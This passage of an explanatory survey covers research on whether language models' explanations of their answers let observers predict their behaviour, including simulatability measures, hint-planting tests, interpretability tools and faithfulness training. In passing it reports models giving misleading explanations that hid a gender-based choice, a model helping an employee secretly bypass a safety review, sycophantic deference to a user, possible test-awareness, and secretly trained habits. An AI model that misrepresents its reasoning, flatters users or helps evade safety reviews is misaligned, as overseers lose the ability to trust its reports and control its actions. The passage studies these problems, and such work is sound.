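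The same tool could produce counterfactual explanations. The model would propose an edit, test it on a fresh copy of itself and adjust it until it found the smallest edit that changed the answer, much as iFlip does with a separate classifier. Trying every alternative for the income data would take 1,919 questions. Because the edit would be tested, the explanation's validity would not depend on the model's self-knowledge.

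Models don't yet use such a tool reliably without further training. When asked what they would have decided without the details, GPT-4.1 called it in only 35% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 8%. Many of the prompts they wrote for the copy also revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, and some left out the question, as if the copy could see the original conversation.

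## Do a language model's explanations let others predict what it would do?

A language model that can't find its own decision boundary may still write explanations that help people predict its answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the reason "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measure how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. This measure extends the experiments in which people read an app's explanations and then predicted its decisions. It works for any kind of explanation because it depends only on whether the predictions are correct.

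### Precision and generality

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes related questions that the explanation might help to answer.
3. An observer reads the original question, the answer and the explanation. For each related question, the observer predicts the model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
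4. The model answers the related questions.

Precision is the share of the observer's predictions that are right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[ h_e(x') = f(x') \right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ is the observer's prediction after reading explanation $e$, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer. If an explanation implies an answer to six questions out of ten and the observer correctly predicts the model's answer to five of those six, the precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

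In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. This sensible explanation would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't.

An explanation could achieve high precision by settling only a few nearly identical questions. Generality therefore measures how varied the questions are, where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions:

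$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*| - 1)} \sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

One way to measure similarity is to ignore common words such as "is" and "the", then divide the number of words the two questions share by the number of different words across both. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Rabat?" share "hard" and "find", out of eight different words. Their similarity is 0.25, so an explanation that let someone predict the model's answers to only these two questions would have a generality of 0.75.

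People don't always agree on what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some observers thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told observers to predict only what followed from the explanation and common knowledge. By this rule, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. Because the first inference relies on common knowledge that pigs are omnivores, a model that doesn't class them that way could fail the test even if its answers were consistent with its explanation.

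On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, people's predictions of the models' answers had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (the correlation was about 0.01). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

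### How much does the explanation add?

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret on its own, because an observer who simply expects correct answers might do nearly as well without an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore has observers predict each answer both without and with the explanation. Its measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

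$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. The same nine-point increase would give a gain of 0.90 if accuracy had started at 90%. A gain of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means they mislead.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The topics included heart disease, income, employees who might quit, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Five language models acted as the observers.

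Explanations helped the observers predict all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but among the leading commercial models, the larger ones' explanations were not clearly more useful.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary randomly. Even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have achieved only a 78% gain. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

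The study calls between about 5% and 15% of explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. However, observers also made many mistakes without explanations, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

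Most misleading explanations don't seem to hide a bias, although the one in the dilemma looks like it does. For income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The study concludes that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features.

### When people make the predictions

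Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using language models as observers. But explanations may help people much less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanations. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, although seeing each question a second time may have added to it.

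Language models acting as observers appeared to benefit far more. Across all the explanations tested, accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer agreed with the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gains of 11% to 37% in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore may not apply to human readers.

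The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. They had more trouble when the new question changed a condition the explanation didn't mention, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied news summaries and medical suggestions, where nobody could predict the model's exact words. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". Students then checked whether these points applied to a new input and whether they appeared in the model's new output, but did not make predictions themselves.

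About 81% to 89% of the expected points appeared in the news summaries, but only 51% to 59% appeared in the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarising, better than they can describe how they use knowledge. The news figures may overstate how much the explanations helped, because almost any summary includes the key event and the study didn't measure what people would have expected without an explanation. The weakness in the medical test was that GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly.

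### Which questions make a fair test?

Suppose a language model judges loans by the bank's rule and explains that, with an income of £30,000, any debt above £5,000 is too high. An observer could guess without this explanation that the model would still refuse the applicant with a debt of £9,900 and would approve her with no debt. The explanation is useful for debts nearer the limit, such as £4,000 and £6,000. The measured gain from the explanation therefore depends on how many such cases the test includes.

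Chen and colleagues had language models write the test cases, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that such questions can test general knowledge instead of the explanation. In its example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which is impossible without knowing what weight the model assigns to the bill. The paper instead pairs real cases from existing datasets, and most pairs differ in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic but works better for tabular data than for free text.

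The type of question affected Hong and Roth's volunteers too. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6 points on questions with an added fact, but lowered it by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5. With 100 predictions for each type, neither figure is precise.

Many studies plant a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model's explanation mentions that the hint changed its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a summary of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly ignore such hints. When a model ignores the hint, researchers have nothing to detect, and Anthropic stopped using this test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

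### Finding causes that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues use a program called CHIVE to look for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, rather than planting hints. When Claude Opus 4.6 finds something unexpected, it edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate check then scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

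In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test three tools that translate a model's activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and, with or without one of the tools, estimated the probability that a given edit would substantially change the model's behaviour.

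None of the tools helped the observer predict which edits would work. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the observer gave a higher probability to an edit that worked than to one that didn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, with no change distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model and with observers from two other companies.

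The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools had succeeded at revealing an odd habit that researchers had secretly trained into a model. Such a habit can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, but a cause that is an ordinary phrase in the prompt doesn't stand out. The tools could only read activations, so these results don't show how well methods that change activations would do.

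### Training models to write more predictive explanations

Karvonen and colleagues used the same experiments to train models to predict the effects of edits, and this skill carried over to planted hints. But a yes-or-no prediction is only useful to someone who already has an edit in mind. They also trained models to write full explanations, because these could reveal a cause nobody had thought of.

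With planted hints, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On behaviours found by CHIVE, the trained explanations helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Stronger observers can already predict a lot from the conversation alone, so an explanation has less room to improve their predictions and more room to worsen them.

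In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models directly for the simulatability of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction succeeds, and is then trained on the new version.

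With planted hints, the improvement was large. Hase and Potts combined the share of influenced answers that the observer detected with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share detected} \times \text{share cleared}}$$

They report a typical rise of 35 points on this measure. In one example, a user described eating her husband's last donut and said she thought it was acceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave the same answer, but its reasoning now showed that it was deferring to her.

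On ordinary related questions, the observer's predictions became only about 2 points more accurate. In two of four datasets, predictions improved just as much for an observer who saw only the answer, which suggests the model had become more consistent rather than better at explaining itself. Hase and Potts deliberately made these questions difficult by keeping only those where the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer.

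Training on hints also didn't help with ordinary questions, or vice versa, and it worked poorly for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can learn?

Explanations might help observers merely because they contain sensible reasoning about the subject, which any capable model could supply. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalised simulatability gain for the top three models in each family.

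| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped others predict its behavior better than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the study presents this as evidence of privileged access. But explanations from other models produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from general reasoning about the case.

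Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three smaller models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A language model again made the predictions. Llama 3's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Those two models' own chains of thought raised that share by an average of 20.3 points, so Llama's was about 90% as useful for predicting them as their own.

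Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found no privileged access when they trained two models on each other's behaviour. They mention that earlier studies with planted hints also disagreed, with Binder and colleagues finding no advantage and Li and colleagues finding one.

The two tests give the outsider very different amounts of information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the outsider was another model that was given only the case in question, and it explained its own answer rather than the tested model's, though the two happened to match. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the outsider had learned from thousands of experiments on the tested model. Both results could therefore be right if a model has a little more information about itself than an uninformed outsider does, but none that a well-informed outsider couldn't learn from its behaviour.

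So the small advantage in the table doesn't establish introspection. Mayne and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that models pick up facts about their own behaviour during training. The negative result doesn't rule introspection out either, because Karvonen and colleagues compared only two models with about 8 billion weights each, and larger models may differ.

### Why not just run the changed input?

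Anyone with access to a model can run it on the changed input, which is more reliable than predicting its answer from an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and defend their test as practice for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaves well because it suspects that researchers are testing it but doesn't write this down. If a tool fails when researchers can check the answer, they have less reason to trust it on questions like these. Success would be less informative than failure, because the hidden causes may differ in kind from those that prompt edits can reveal.

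The objection also depends on having access to the model. A refused applicant usually can't send the bank's model hundreds of edited applications, so she has to rely on the explanation. An auditor who can run the model still has to choose which of many possible edits to try, and an explanation can suggest some. Those suggestions don't have to come from the model itself, though. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an activation tool had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. The models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Testing such guesses is also cheap, since a complete CHIVE investigation of one behaviour costs about $1 to $2.
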